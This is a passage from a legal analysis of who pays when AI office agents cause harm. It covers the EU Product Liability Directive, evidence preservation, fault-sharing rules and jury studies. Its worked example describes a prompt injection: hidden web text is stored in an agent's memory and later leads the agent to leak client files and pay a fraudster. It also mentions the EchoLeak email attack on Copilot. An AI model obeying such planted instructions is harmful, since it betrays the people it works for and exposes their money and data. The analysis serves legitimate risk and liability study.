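| Draft law prepared | Belgium, Cyprus, Czech Republic, Denmark, Finland, Germany, Italy, Netherlands, Poland, Slovakia, Slovenia, Sweden |
| First steps, but no published draft | Austria, Bulgaria, Estonia, France, Ireland, Latvia, Romania |
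| No known public progress | Greece, Luxembourg, Malta, Portugal, Spain |

Germany has since enacted its law. Parliament passed it on October 8 and the official gazette published it on October 27, according to *Neue Produkthaftung*, an Austrian software developer's guide (Januschewsky, 2026). Austria is late. As of December 4, it had only a ministry draft, and the government had not yet sent parliament a bill.

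The European Commission can start infringement proceedings against states that miss the deadline for adopting the directive. The Brussels Times' *EU targets majority of member states for missed deadlines on key reforms* (2026) describes the first step for several other directives, a formal letter that gives the government two months to respond. This does little for someone harmed in the meantime, because under general EU law a person cannot enforce a directive against a private company until the state has adopted it. National courts must interpret existing law in line with the directive where the wording allows, and the victim may be able to claim compensation from the state for its delay. An Austrian harmed by an agent in January 2027 might therefore still have to argue that software is a product under Austria's 1988 law.

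CMS's *Transposition Time* points out that Northern Ireland, although outside the EU, also has to implement the directive by December 9. Someone in Belfast could then have a claim over pure software that someone in London would probably not have under the Consumer Protection Act 1987.

An agent that reached the market earlier stays under the old rules unless someone substantially modifies it. Under the recitals, a major software update or an AI system's continued learning can count as a substantial modification. A vendor that gave an old agent access to new accounts in 2027 might bring it under the new rules.

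### Who may claim, and for which losses

Only natural persons have a right to compensation under Article 5, although an insurer that has paid a victim can take over the claim. Article 6 limits compensation to three types of damage: death and injury, including medically recognized psychological harm; damage to property, except the defective product itself and property used exclusively for professional purposes; and the destruction or corruption of data not used for professional purposes.

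| Loss caused by an agent | Compensation under the directive? |
|---|---|
| Injury from a machine the agent controls | Yes |
| A diagnosed anxiety disorder | Yes |
| Damage to a laptop the owner uses at home and for work | Yes |
| Deleted family photos | Yes, including the cost of restoring them |
| Deleted photos the owner also uses for work | No |
| A company's deleted client database | No |
| Money paid to a fraudster | No |
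| A leaked tax file | No, but data protection law may help |

Suppose the accounting firm and its client were in Germany. Neither could use the directive to recover the money they lost to the fraudster, because the recitals exclude "pure economic loss". If the firm is a company, it could not claim under the directive at all. If the theft left the client with diagnosed depression, the client could claim for treatment and lost income, but not for the stolen money, because that loss did not result from the illness.

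The directive leaves claims under contract, negligence and data protection law in place, so the client's chances vary by country. German tort law usually does not compensate purely financial harm caused by carelessness, while French law has no general rule against compensating such harm.

### How a court would judge the default

Under Article 7, a product is defective if it lacks "the safety that a person is entitled to expect" or that the law requires. Courts must consider what the public at large is entitled to expect, so the test resembles the American consumer expectations test. However, the word "entitled" weakens the vendor's argument that buyers should now expect some prompt injection, because people can have a right to a safer product even if they are used to an unsafe one.

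Article 7(2) tells courts to consider all the circumstances, several of which matter for default settings:

- **Foreseeable use.** This includes reasonable misuse, such as a lapse of concentration. Clicking straight through a setup screen would probably qualify.
- **Learning.** A manufacturer whose design allows a product to develop unexpected behaviour remains liable for the resulting harm. A claimant could cite this if an agent saved a planted instruction and followed it a week later.
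- **Connected products.** The vendor has to allow for the mail, storage and other services that customers will foreseeably connect.
- **Cybersecurity requirements.** From December 2027, these will include the Cyber Resilience Act's duty to ship products with a secure default configuration.

A warning does not make a defective product safe. According to the recitals, a manufacturer cannot avoid liability "simply by listing all conceivable side effects of a product", because the test is how safe the product is. A warning can still affect liability, since courts consider how the vendor presents the product, and a user who ignored a clear notice shown just before a payment might be partly at fault.

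Under Article 7(3), a claimant also cannot prove a product defective merely by showing that a better one exists. This rule applies more naturally to a competitor's agent than to a safer setting within the same agent.

### Getting evidence from the vendor

Article 9 gives claimants access to evidence that only the vendor holds. Once a claimant has shown that the claim is plausible, the court must order the vendor to disclose relevant evidence. The court must limit disclosure to what is necessary and proportionate and protect trade secrets. It can also require the vendor to compile new documents from its records. In a dispute over a default, a claimant might ask for tests that compared the two modes and for the setting's change history. The vendor can request evidence too, such as the claimant's record of approved prompts. These powers will be a big change in some countries, and Reed Smith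 reports that Belgium's government has acknowledged that they go beyond its existing rules.

Under Article 10, the claimant has to prove the defect, the damage and the causal link between them, but gets some help. The court must presume a defect if:

- the vendor fails to disclose evidence as ordered
- the product breaks a mandatory safety requirement meant to prevent that kind of damage
- an obvious malfunction caused the damage during foreseeable use

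If the product is defective and the damage is typical of the defect, the court must also presume that the defect caused the damage. Where technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, the claimant has to show only that a defect or a causal link is likely. According to the recitals, the claimant doesn't have to explain how the AI system works. The vendor can rebut any of these presumptions.

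The European Justice Forum, which represents business interests, has asked the Commission for guidance on the presumptions, according to the law firm Faegre Drinker's *Transposing the EU’s New Product Liability Directive*. At a forum meeting in March, business leaders and lawyers warned that uneven national laws would increase litigation. Their concern has some basis because the proposals in Finland and Sweden use less demanding wording than the directive's "excessive difficulties", and the directive does not expressly allow states to vary that threshold.

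A claimant who objects to a default may need the presumptions less than one who objects to a model's mistake. The claimant can show that an agent was able to delete files without asking, and doesn't have to examine the language model to do so. Proving that the default caused the loss can be harder, for example if the user would probably have approved the deletion anyway.

### Who counts as the manufacturer

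The vendor normally counts as a manufacturer because it develops the agent. A business that puts its own name on someone else's product also counts as a manufacturer under Article 4(10). ActuIA emphasizes this risk for companies that sell agents under their own brand. A maker of household budgeting software that rebrands a vendor's agent is strictly liable for the agent's defects, even if it cannot change the default.

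Besides the vendor, the developer of the underlying model may be liable for a defective component. If the vendor is outside the EU, its importer and authorized representative in the EU are also liable, so consumers have someone there to sue. Open-source software is exempt if its developers supply it outside any commercial activity, but a company that builds it into a commercial product is liable for its defects.

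A business also becomes a manufacturer under Article 8(2) if it substantially modifies an agent outside the original manufacturer's control and then supplies it or puts it into service. Product safety law may define what counts as substantial. If it does not, the change must alter the product's performance, purpose or type in a way the manufacturer's risk assessment did not foresee, and must also create or increase a hazard. Turning on logged-in mode with the vendor's own switch would hardly qualify, as under the AI LEAD Act, but removing the agent's approval checks and offering the result to customers probably would.

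A deploying organization that only uses an agent it bought is not a manufacturer. Januschewsky gives the example of a tax adviser who prepares client letters with ChatGPT. But a firm that builds its own agent counts as a manufacturer, because Article 4(10) expressly includes anyone who develops a product for their own use. If such an agent wiped a customer's private files, the firm could be strictly liable even if it has never sold software.

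### Updates and later changes

Manufacturers can usually escape liability by proving that the defect probably did not exist when the product reached the market. Article 11(2) removes this defence for defects caused by software updates or a lack of security updates, when these are within the manufacturer's control. A vendor has control for as long as it can supply updates. If an agent ships with memory off and an update later turns it on, the vendor cannot escape liability for a resulting defect by showing that the agent was safe on delivery.

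The directive does not require anyone to issue updates, and a vendor is not liable if a user fails to install a security update the vendor supplied. That exception rarely helps vendors of cloud agents, because they install the updates themselves.

Article 11 also protects a manufacturer if scientific and technical knowledge at the time could not have revealed the defect. Finland has never allowed this defence and will continue to exclude it, while Germany keeps it for most products. The defence would be of little use to a vendor sued over prompt injection in logged-in mode, since OpenAI and others had described the danger publicly. It might be more useful if the attack were of a completely new kind.

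Claimants can sue within three years of when they knew, or should have known, about the damage, the defect and who was liable. Their right to sue normally expires ten years after the product reached the market. A substantial modification starts a new ten-year period, but an ordinary update doesn't.

### Other people's fault and contract terms

Under Article 13, a third party's contribution to the damage does not reduce the vendor's liability to the victim. The recitals give the example of a hacker who exploits a vulnerability. A deploying organization that carelessly kept the default is also a third party in relation to the victim. Courts can reduce compensation only for the fault of the injured person or of someone for whom that person is responsible.

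If several companies are liable under the directive, the victim can recover the full amount from any one of them. The company that pays can then seek recourse from the others under national law. A manufacturer can agree in advance to waive recourse against a small software company whose component it uses, but this does not affect the victim. Article 14 gives no right of recourse to a deploying organization that has compensated its own client, unless that organization is liable as a manufacturer or in another role the directive covers.

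Article 15 prevents contracts from limiting or excluding liability towards the injured person. A consumer who accepted a liability cap of 12 months' fees is not bound by it when claiming for damage the directive covers. The cap still applies, as far as national law allows, when a business customer sues for financial loss.

### The same deletion at home and at work

Suppose a new agent goes on sale in Germany in February 2027. By default, it deletes files permanently without asking. A consumer tells it to remove duplicate pictures from a laptop, and it deletes 20,000 family photos, originals included. A specialist recovers most of them for €900. The vendor's help page had advised users to turn on approval for deletions.

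The consumer has a good claim for the €900. The photos are private data, and the directive covers the cost of restoring them. Deleting the originals looks like an obvious malfunction, so the court would probably presume a defect. The help page doesn't remedy the defect, and any liability cap in the vendor's terms has no effect. If a free backup exists, the consumer gets nothing for material loss. The consumer can claim for the sentimental value of the lost photos only if national law compensates it.

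Consumers with similar losses can sue together, under conditions that vary by country. Austria, for example, requires at least 50 consumers with essentially similar facts, and the Czech Republic requires 10, according to Wolf Theiss' *EU Product Liability Directive Tracker 2026* (2026).

Suppose the same agent, with the same default, deletes a small company's client database, which costs €60,000 to rebuild. The company has no claim under the directive, because it is not a natural person and the data is used for professional purposes. A self-employed bookkeeper is a natural person but would still have no claim for the loss of professional data. The company has to rely on its contract, and if that limits the vendor's liability to the annual fees of €4,320, it recovers at most about 7 percent of its loss. PocketOS would have been in a similar position if it had been in the EU and Railway had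 not recovered its data.

According to the recitals, the directive excludes professional data to avoid too many lawsuits. A large company can negotiate its contract or buy insurance, so it needs the directive less, but a bookkeeper working alone is hardly better protected than a consumer. The exclusion could also affect which defaults vendors choose. A vendor that sells everybody the same version has a reason to make it safer for everybody. But vendors already give consumers and businesses different settings, so a vendor could require approval for deletions only on consumer plans.

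### The withdrawn AI Liability Directive

The Commission proposed a second law, the AI Liability Directive, in 2022. It would have helped individuals and companies sue for carelessness under national law, for any type of loss which that law compensates. Courts could have ordered disclosure of evidence about high-risk AI systems. If a claimant proved that a defendant had been careless, courts could have presumed that the carelessness caused the system's harmful output. For systems that were not high-risk, the presumption would have applied only where the causal link was excessively difficult to prove.

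The Commission withdrew the proposal in 2025. On October 22, 2026, members of the European Parliament argued over whether to revive it. Soares (2026), in *European Parliament Divided on How to Govern AI At Home and Abroad*, reports that Commissioner Jozef Síkela blamed "big reluctance" among national governments, which made agreement unlikely. He added that the AI Act and the new product liability rules already addressed some of the same issues.

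Socialists and Greens wanted the withdrawn law reinstated. Alex Agius Saliba, a Maltese Socialist, called its withdrawal "a big mistake" (Stanciuc, 2026, *Von der Leyen’s centrist allies clash over AI liability rules*). Brando Benifei, an Italian Socialist who helped negotiate the AI Act, had argued shortly before the debate that fines under that Act punish companies without compensating victims, who still struggle to prove fault and causation. Kim van Sparrentak, a Dutch Green, asked for a liability act that also covers the testing and development of AI. She compared AI to an exploding phone charger, for which everyone would hold the manufacturer liable.

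Arba Kokalari, a Swedish member of the centre-right, replied that the AI Act already provides a full set of rules, parts of which are not yet in force. She also argued that Europe must lead in developing AI if it wants to shape global rules, and that its developers are falling behind American and Chinese competitors. But the centre-right is not united on this. The German conservative Axel Voss proposed an international inspection system that would include liability requirements.

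Van Sparrentak's comparison doesn't identify the gap very well, because the new directive would already make the manufacturer liable if a defective agent caused a fire in someone's home. Her point about testing is stronger, because the directive covers only products that have reached the market or gone into service. Risto Uuk of the Future of Life Institute likewise said in an interview for *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?* (Jahangir, 2026) that neither people nor European businesses are fully protected when large AI companies' experiments cause harm.

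Benifei's argument is most relevant to the accounting firm and its client, who lost only money and would have to sue the vendor under national law. But the 2022 proposal would have helped them only a little. The firm's agent would not normally be high-risk, so they would have had no special right to the vendor's evidence, and at most a presumption of causation once they had proved carelessness. The proposal also would not have made financial losses recoverable in countries whose tort law excludes them, and a revived version would have to do so to give the client a reliable claim against the vendor.

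## Dividing a loss after an incident

An invented case shows how evidence, contracts and fault affect the division of a loss after an incident. An American accounting firm with 100 staff pays $36,000 a year for an office agent, and the contract caps the vendor's liability at 12 months' fees. The agent reads a web page and saves an instruction hidden in the text to its memory. Weeks later, while logged in to the firm's accounts, it follows the instruction by sending client files to a fraudster and paying a false invoice. The firm loses $200,000 and its clients lose $300,000.

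| Date | Event | Whose act |
|---|---|---|
| January 12 | The agent arrives with memory off, logged-in mode on and approval required for payments | Vendor |
| February 9 | An update turns memory on for every customer | Vendor |
| February 20 | An administrator turns off approval for payments | Firm |
| March 2 | Hidden text puts an instruction into the agent's memory | Fraudster |
| April 10 | The agent sends the files and pays the invoice | Fraudster, through the agent |
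| April 14 | The firm notices | |

On April 14, the firm knows only that money and files are missing. It has to reconstruct the rest of the table before it can work out who owes what.

### Preserving the evidence

The firm should call its bank and cut off the agent's logins immediately, but leave the agent's memory alone until someone has copied it. Depending on the product, switching memory off can delete the entries or hide them from users. *Beyond Predictable Paths* (2026), a paper on reporting incidents that involve agents, recommends recording a memory in full if the agent can write to it. A screenshot of one suspicious entry would not show whether the fraudster had planted others.

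Logs can also become unavailable. Fivetran's tool for copying OpenAI's business logs can retrieve only the last 30 days of several of them, according to its documentation, *OpenAI Compliance Platform*. On April 14, the tool could retrieve those logs only back to March 15, so they would not show how the instruction got into memory on March 2. Anthropic's *Access audit logs* describes an export that covers 180 days but leaves out the content of chats, which the customer must export separately.

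Other records exist only if the customer asked for them beforehand. According to Anthropic's *Monitor Cowork activity with OpenTelemetry*, Claude Cowork exports event records only after an administrator sets up a destination for them. Anthropic's Compliance API, which lets larger customers retrieve records, includes a feed of logins, administrative actions and configuration changes. *Compliance API 常见问题*, a Chinese-language Anthropic help page, says that Anthropic keeps the feed for six years, but that it starts on the day the customer first enabled the API. A firm that enabled the API on April 14 could not use the feed to find out what happened on February 20. Logging therefore belongs in the inventory of default settings.

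An organization that runs an agent on its own computers is better placed to investigate an incident. Gruber and Hilgert (2026), in *Foundations for Investigations of Agentic AI Systems*, examined the files OpenClaw leaves on a machine. They found earlier copies of its settings, transcripts of conversations and actions, and its memory in plain text files. Some short-lived logs were in the computer's temporary folder, which many systems clear on restart, so an investigator should copy the disk first.

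The firm should also keep original messages and files, because the details of how an agent produced its output are often lost when people paste it into an email or a ticketing system (*Auditable Agents*, 2026). In the United States, a party that expects a lawsuit must preserve relevant evidence. The firm should therefore keep its own records intact and immediately write to the vendor asking it to do the same.

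### Records that only the vendor holds

Dehghantanha and Homayoun (2026), in *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access*, imagine three investigations of the same incident, in which a financial adviser's AI assistant steers clients towards a fraudulent product. The advisory firm has the prompts, logs and records of the assistant's actions. The model's developer also has the model and its training data, while a regulator starts with little more than the harmful outputs. The paper concludes that the evidence that best explains the cause is often the hardest for the harmed party to get. The company that holds this evidence may also be the one that would have to pay for the loss.

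*Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) lists the records an investigator needs. The table applies that list, and the same division of access, to an office agent that runs on the vendor's computers.

| Record | Who normally holds it | What it helps to prove |
|---|---|---|
| Bank records, emails and the employee's account of the task | Firm | The size of the loss, and whether anyone approved the payment |
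| Logins and permissions given to the agent | Firm | What the agent could reach |
| Memory entries and their dates | Vendor; the firm can copy what the vendor displays | When the instruction got in |
| Changes made by the firm's administrators | Both, if logging was on | Who chose a setting |
| Everything the model read, and its written reasoning | Vendor, unless the firm exported it | What the agent was responding to |
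| Exact model version and safety filters | Vendor only | Whether a later test uses the same product |
| Internal record of changes to the default | Vendor only | Why the vendor turned memory on |
| Tests of the setting, and attacks on other customers | Vendor only | What the vendor knew |

Without the vendor's records, outsiders can often only guess at the cause of an incident. In 2025, researchers reported EchoLeak, a flaw that could let a malicious email make Microsoft 365 Copilot reveal confidential data. Microsoft fixed the flaw, but Ezell and colleagues could not tell from public information whether Copilot had failed to recognize the hidden commands as hostile or had recognized them and followed them anyway. They would have needed Copilot's logs, its reasoning and the change history of its defences.

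The firm needs less of this material in a dispute about a default, because it can prove that memory was on without explaining why the model followed the planted instruction. It needs the vendor's records mainly to show what the vendor knew on February 9, for example that the same attack had already worked on other customers.

Some customers have agreements under which the vendor stores none of their prompts or outputs by default. An accounting firm might want this to protect its clients' confidentiality, but after a loss there may be no record of what the agent read. Ezell and colleagues suggest keeping logs for longer when agents help with financial decisions or use people's accounts. A firm concerned about confidentiality could export the logs and store them itself.

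### Who chose the setting, and when

The firm needs to know what the settings were on two dates. Memory had to be on both when the agent saved the instruction on March 2 and when it acted on that instruction on April 10. Payment approval mattered only on April 10.

The investigation also has to establish whether the vendor, an administrator or an employee chose each setting, and what warning that person saw. Administrative logs can answer part of this. OpenAI added them to its business records in December 2025, in files that nobody can alter, according to OpenAI's *New tools for ChatGPT Enterprise*. But a customer's log may not show a change that the vendor made for all customers, because none of the customer's administrators made it.

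The monthly screenshots recommended earlier can fill that gap. If memory is off in January's screenshots and on in February's, and a complete administrative log shows no change in between, the vendor almost certainly turned it on. If the log is incomplete, the vendor could argue that somebody at the firm did it.

### Whether the safer setting would have prevented the loss

A risky setting matters legally only if it contributed to the loss. The firm should check separately whether each safer setting would have prevented or reduced each loss, because the answers can differ.

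| Safer setting | False invoice | Client files |
|---|---|---|
| Memory off | Probably prevented | Probably prevented |
| Access to one account per task | Not prevented, if the task needed the payment system | Prevented, if the files were in another account |
| Approval required for payments | Prevented, if the employee would have read the prompt | Not prevented |

The comparison has to include what people would have done. If the employee needed the agent to pay invoices on April 10, the employee would have logged it in even if it had been logged out by default. If the employee had approved each of the last 300 payments within two seconds, the vendor could fairly say that one more prompt would have made no difference.

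Repeating the attack once with the safer setting on proves little. Gruber and Hilgert stress that identical inputs need not produce identical traces. The outcome can also depend on the model version, the random seed and the state of connected tools. Dehghantanha and Homayoun warn that the vendor may have updated or retired the model since the incident. They call for a verifiable, time-stamped record tying each action to the model and configuration that produced it, but no such record is standard yet.

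Repeating the test many times gives better evidence. Suppose the safer setting is a stricter filter on what the agent may save. In 100 trials with each filter, the hidden text gets into memory 70 times with the original and 40 times with the stricter one. If the stricter filter stops every attack that the original would have stopped, it would have prevented 30 of the 70 successful attacks, or 43 percent. A civil claimant normally has to show that prevention was more likely than not, so this claim would fail. If the stricter filter let in only 30 attacks, it would have prevented 57 percent, and the claim could succeed.

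Settings that remove a capability altogether are easier to judge. An agent with no memory cannot carry an instruction from March 2 to April 10 in any run of the test.

### Contract, then tort, then recourse

The firm should start with its contract, which can limit every later claim between it and the vendor. It needs to check whether the vendor broke a promise, whether an exclusion applies, how much it can recover under the cap, and whether it agreed to indemnify the vendor. It should also notify its insurers at this stage, even if it expects a dispute over an AI exclusion, because policies often require prompt notice.

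The next basis for a claim is tort, which matters mainly to the clients because they have no contract with the vendor. They can sue the firm under their contracts with it, but the economic loss rule may defeat their tort claim against the vendor.

The firm and the vendor cannot settle recourse between them until it is clear what each owes the clients. If the firm pays the clients the full $300,000 and the vendor was also liable to them, the firm can claim the vendor's share. The vendor will then rely on the cap or the indemnity. If the vendor was never liable to the clients, there is usually no shared debt to divide, and the firm has only its contract claim.

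### Rules for sharing fault

Suppose a court finds that the clients did nothing wrong and that the vendor was 40 percent at fault for shipping the agent with memory on and access to every account. It finds the firm 60 percent at fault for turning off payment approval and, despite warnings, keeping client files where the agent could access them.

Under comparative fault, a claimant's own share of the fault reduces its compensation. The firm could therefore recover at most 40 percent of its $200,000 in tort, or $80,000. Many American states bar the claim once the claimant's share reaches 50 or 51 percent, which would leave this firm with nothing in tort even if the economic loss rule did not apply. A few states still follow contributory negligence, under which a claimant who is even 1 percent at fault recovers nothing. American courts don't usually divide contract damages by fault, so the firm's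 contract claim can survive these rules, subject to the cap.

Other rules determine how much each defendant owes the clients. Under several liability, a defendant pays only its own share. Under joint and several liability, the victim can collect the whole award from any responsible defendant, which can then seek contribution from the others. Some states impose joint and several liability only on a defendant with most of the fault. English law generally holds each wrongdoer who caused the same damage liable for all of it and lets them claim contributions from one another.

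The choice matters most when one defendant cannot pay. If the firm went bankrupt and paid nothing, its clients would recover the following from the vendor:

| Rule | Vendor pays | Clients go without |
|---|---|---|
| Several liability | $120,000 | $180,000 |
| Joint and several liability | $300,000 | nothing |
| Joint and several only above 50 percent of the fault | $120,000 | $180,000 |

Under joint and several liability, a vendor with 1 percent of the fault might have to pay the whole loss, so vendors can object that the rule makes them guarantee the finances of customers they barely know. This is a hardship, but under several liability, clients who had no part in the decision would bear whatever the customer could not pay. The vendor can at least insure against that shortfall or charge for it.

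An organization's share of fault can also depend on whether the court adds its employees' fault to its own. In *Spencer v. Johnson*, a Pennsylvania case cited by Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026), a jury put 19 percent of the fault on an employee and 45 percent on the employer. The court held the employer jointly and severally liable because the combined 64 percent was above the state's 60 percent threshold. By the same reasoning, an accounting firm could not stay below a threshold by having part of the fault assigned to the administrator who turned off approvals.

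The 40–60 split leaves out the fraudster. Some states let jurors assign fault to a wrongdoer who is not in court. If jurors assigned half the fault to the fraudster and several liability applied, the clients could collect only $150,000 from the vendor and the firm together.

### The $500,000 loss under different contracts

The total loss is the firm's $200,000 plus the clients' $300,000. The sums below assume that the clients recover in full and the firm stays solvent. The first three rows also assume that the vendor breached the contract and pays the full $36,000 cap.

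| Arrangement | Firm's share of its own loss | Firm's share of clients' losses | Firm bears | Vendor bears |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Firm indemnifies the vendor for client claims | $200,000 − $36,000 = $164,000 | $300,000 | $464,000 | $36,000 |
| Clients can recover only from the firm | $200,000 − $36,000 = $164,000 | $300,000 | $464,000 | $36,000 |
| No indemnity; clients can sue the vendor in tort | $200,000 − $36,000 = $164,000 | 60% × $300,000 = $180,000 | $344,000 | $156,000 |
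| Contract follows fault | 60% × $200,000 = $120,000 | 60% × $300,000 = $180,000 | $300,000 | $200,000 |

The firm has 60 percent of the fault but, with the indemnity, bears almost 93 percent of the loss. It bears the same amount without the indemnity if the economic loss rule keeps the clients from suing the vendor. Removing the indemnity therefore helps the firm only where outsiders have a claim against the vendor.

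Where they do have one, the indemnity costs the firm $120,000, the difference between $464,000 and $344,000. The cap costs it another $44,000, because the vendor's 40 percent share of the firm's own loss is $80,000 and the cap allows only $36,000. A firm that can negotiate only one of these terms should choose the indemnity. A cap of ten times annual fees, or $360,000, would cover the vendor's entire $200,000 share.

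The $344,000 result also depends on whom the clients sue. Under joint and several liability, they might collect all $300,000 from the firm, which would then claim a $120,000 contribution from the vendor. If the cap covers contribution claims and the vendor has already paid $36,000, the firm gets nothing more and again bears $464,000. If the clients collect from the vendor instead, the vendor can recover only the firm's $180,000 share, and the firm bears $344,000. The contract should say that the cap doesn't apply to contribution, so that which company bears the $120,000 doesn't depend on whom the clients sue.

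If the vendor broke no promise, it doesn't owe the $36,000 either. The firm would then bear the full $500,000 in the first two arrangements and $380,000 in the third.

### Colorado's rule for developers and deployers

When a developer and a deployer face a claim over an automated decision, Colorado's *Senate Bill 26-189* requires the court to allocate fault between them according to their "relative fault for the violation". The law was approved on May 14, 2026, and applies to decisions made from January 1, 2027. Its definition of a developer includes a company that sells the system, so the term would normally cover a vendor.

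The rule applies only to claims under state discrimination law where the technology materially influenced an important decision about someone, such as one involving a job, a loan, housing or health care. It would not cover the false invoice or the leaked files. It could apply if an employer used a vendor's agent to rank job applicants and the ranking was discriminatory. According to the Colorado General Assembly's official summary, *Automated Decision-Making Technology*, the act creates no new right for individuals to sue and no joint and several liability beyond what existing law allows.

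The act voids contract terms that make one company indemnify another for the other's part in the discrimination. If a similar rule covered the $500,000 case, the firm would not have to reimburse the vendor for its $120,000 share of the client claims. The cap on the firm's own loss would probably still apply, because the act does not affect other commercial terms.

The act also requires developers to tell deployers about material updates, which expressly include changes to default settings that are likely to affect the system's results. Developers must keep version numbers, change logs and their notices for at least three years, and deployers must also keep records for three years. Only the attorney general can enforce these duties, but the records should make it much easier to establish who changed what.

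A developer is liable only if the deployer used the system in a way the developer intended, documented, marketed, advertised, configured or contracted for. The word "configured" should help a deployer that kept a default setting, since the developer chose that setting. A developer whose instructions prohibited the use would probably argue the opposite, and no court has yet had to decide the question.

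### How mock jurors assign blame

In the United States, juries often set the percentages of fault, and jurors may want to blame the software. Nguyen and colleagues tested this in *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?*, with 199 US participants and four fictional accidents involving a faked kidnapping call, a harmful weight-loss plan, a leaked manuscript and deleted business data. Each participant judged two accidents, first dividing fault among the victim, the company offering the AI system, the person who prompted it and the system itself. The researchers then explained that an AI system cannot bear legal fault, and participants divided the fault again without the system.

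In the first round, 36 percent of participants put some blame on the AI system in at least one case. This produced 97 judgments in which the system's share had to go to another party. In 73 percent of them, the victim or the person who prompted the system received more blame than before.

Part of that increase is arithmetic, because the remaining shares must still add up to 100 percent when the AI is removed. Suppose a participant assigns 10 percent to the victim, 40 to the company, 35 to the person who prompted the system and 15 to the AI. Without the AI, scaling the other shares proportionally gives roughly 12, 47 and 41. Compared with this rescaling, participants shifted blame to the victim or the prompter in 27 percent of the judgments. One participant who started from these numbers raised the victim's share to 25 percent, 13 points above the rescaled share. On a $300,000 loss, that difference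 would cost the victim $39,000.

The experiment does not test how jurors would divide fault between a vendor and its business customer. Nguyen and colleagues call the company offering the system the "deployer" and the person prompting it the "user", and they expect companies in the supply chain to settle their own shares by contract. Participants also worked alone and online, and all had at least a bachelor's degree, whereas real jurors deliberate together and are more varied.

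The manuscript case comes closest to a dispute over a default. An editor uploaded an author's unpublished novel to an AI service that trained on users' uploads unless they opted out. Other users later retrieved long excerpts, and the author lost a $100,000 book deal. The researchers designed the case to produce a split of about 45 percent of the blame each for the company and the editor and 10 percent for the author, and participants' average was close to that. The researchers also told participants that the company could have asked for consent and the editor could have opted out, so the even split partly reflects how the case was written.

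Nguyen and colleagues also told some participants about rules such as the 50 percent bar. These participants rarely moved a share across a threshold afterwards, doing so in 10 of 258 judgments, compared with 3 of 131 among participants who had not been told about that threshold. One participant cut a victim's fault from 50 to 49 percent, just enough to save the claim. An accounting firm at 60 percent fault should not count on jurors to reduce its share enough to save its claim.

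The researchers propose joint and several liability for companies and users that deploy or use generative AI carelessly. In the $500,000 case, that would protect the clients if the firm could not pay. It would not help if jurors shifted the blame to the clients. In 23 of the 97 judgments, jurors shifted blame to the victims and none to the person who prompted the system. The clients' lawyers could make that less likely by showing jurors the setting history, which shows that someone at the vendor made a decision on February 9 and someone at the firm made another on February 20.
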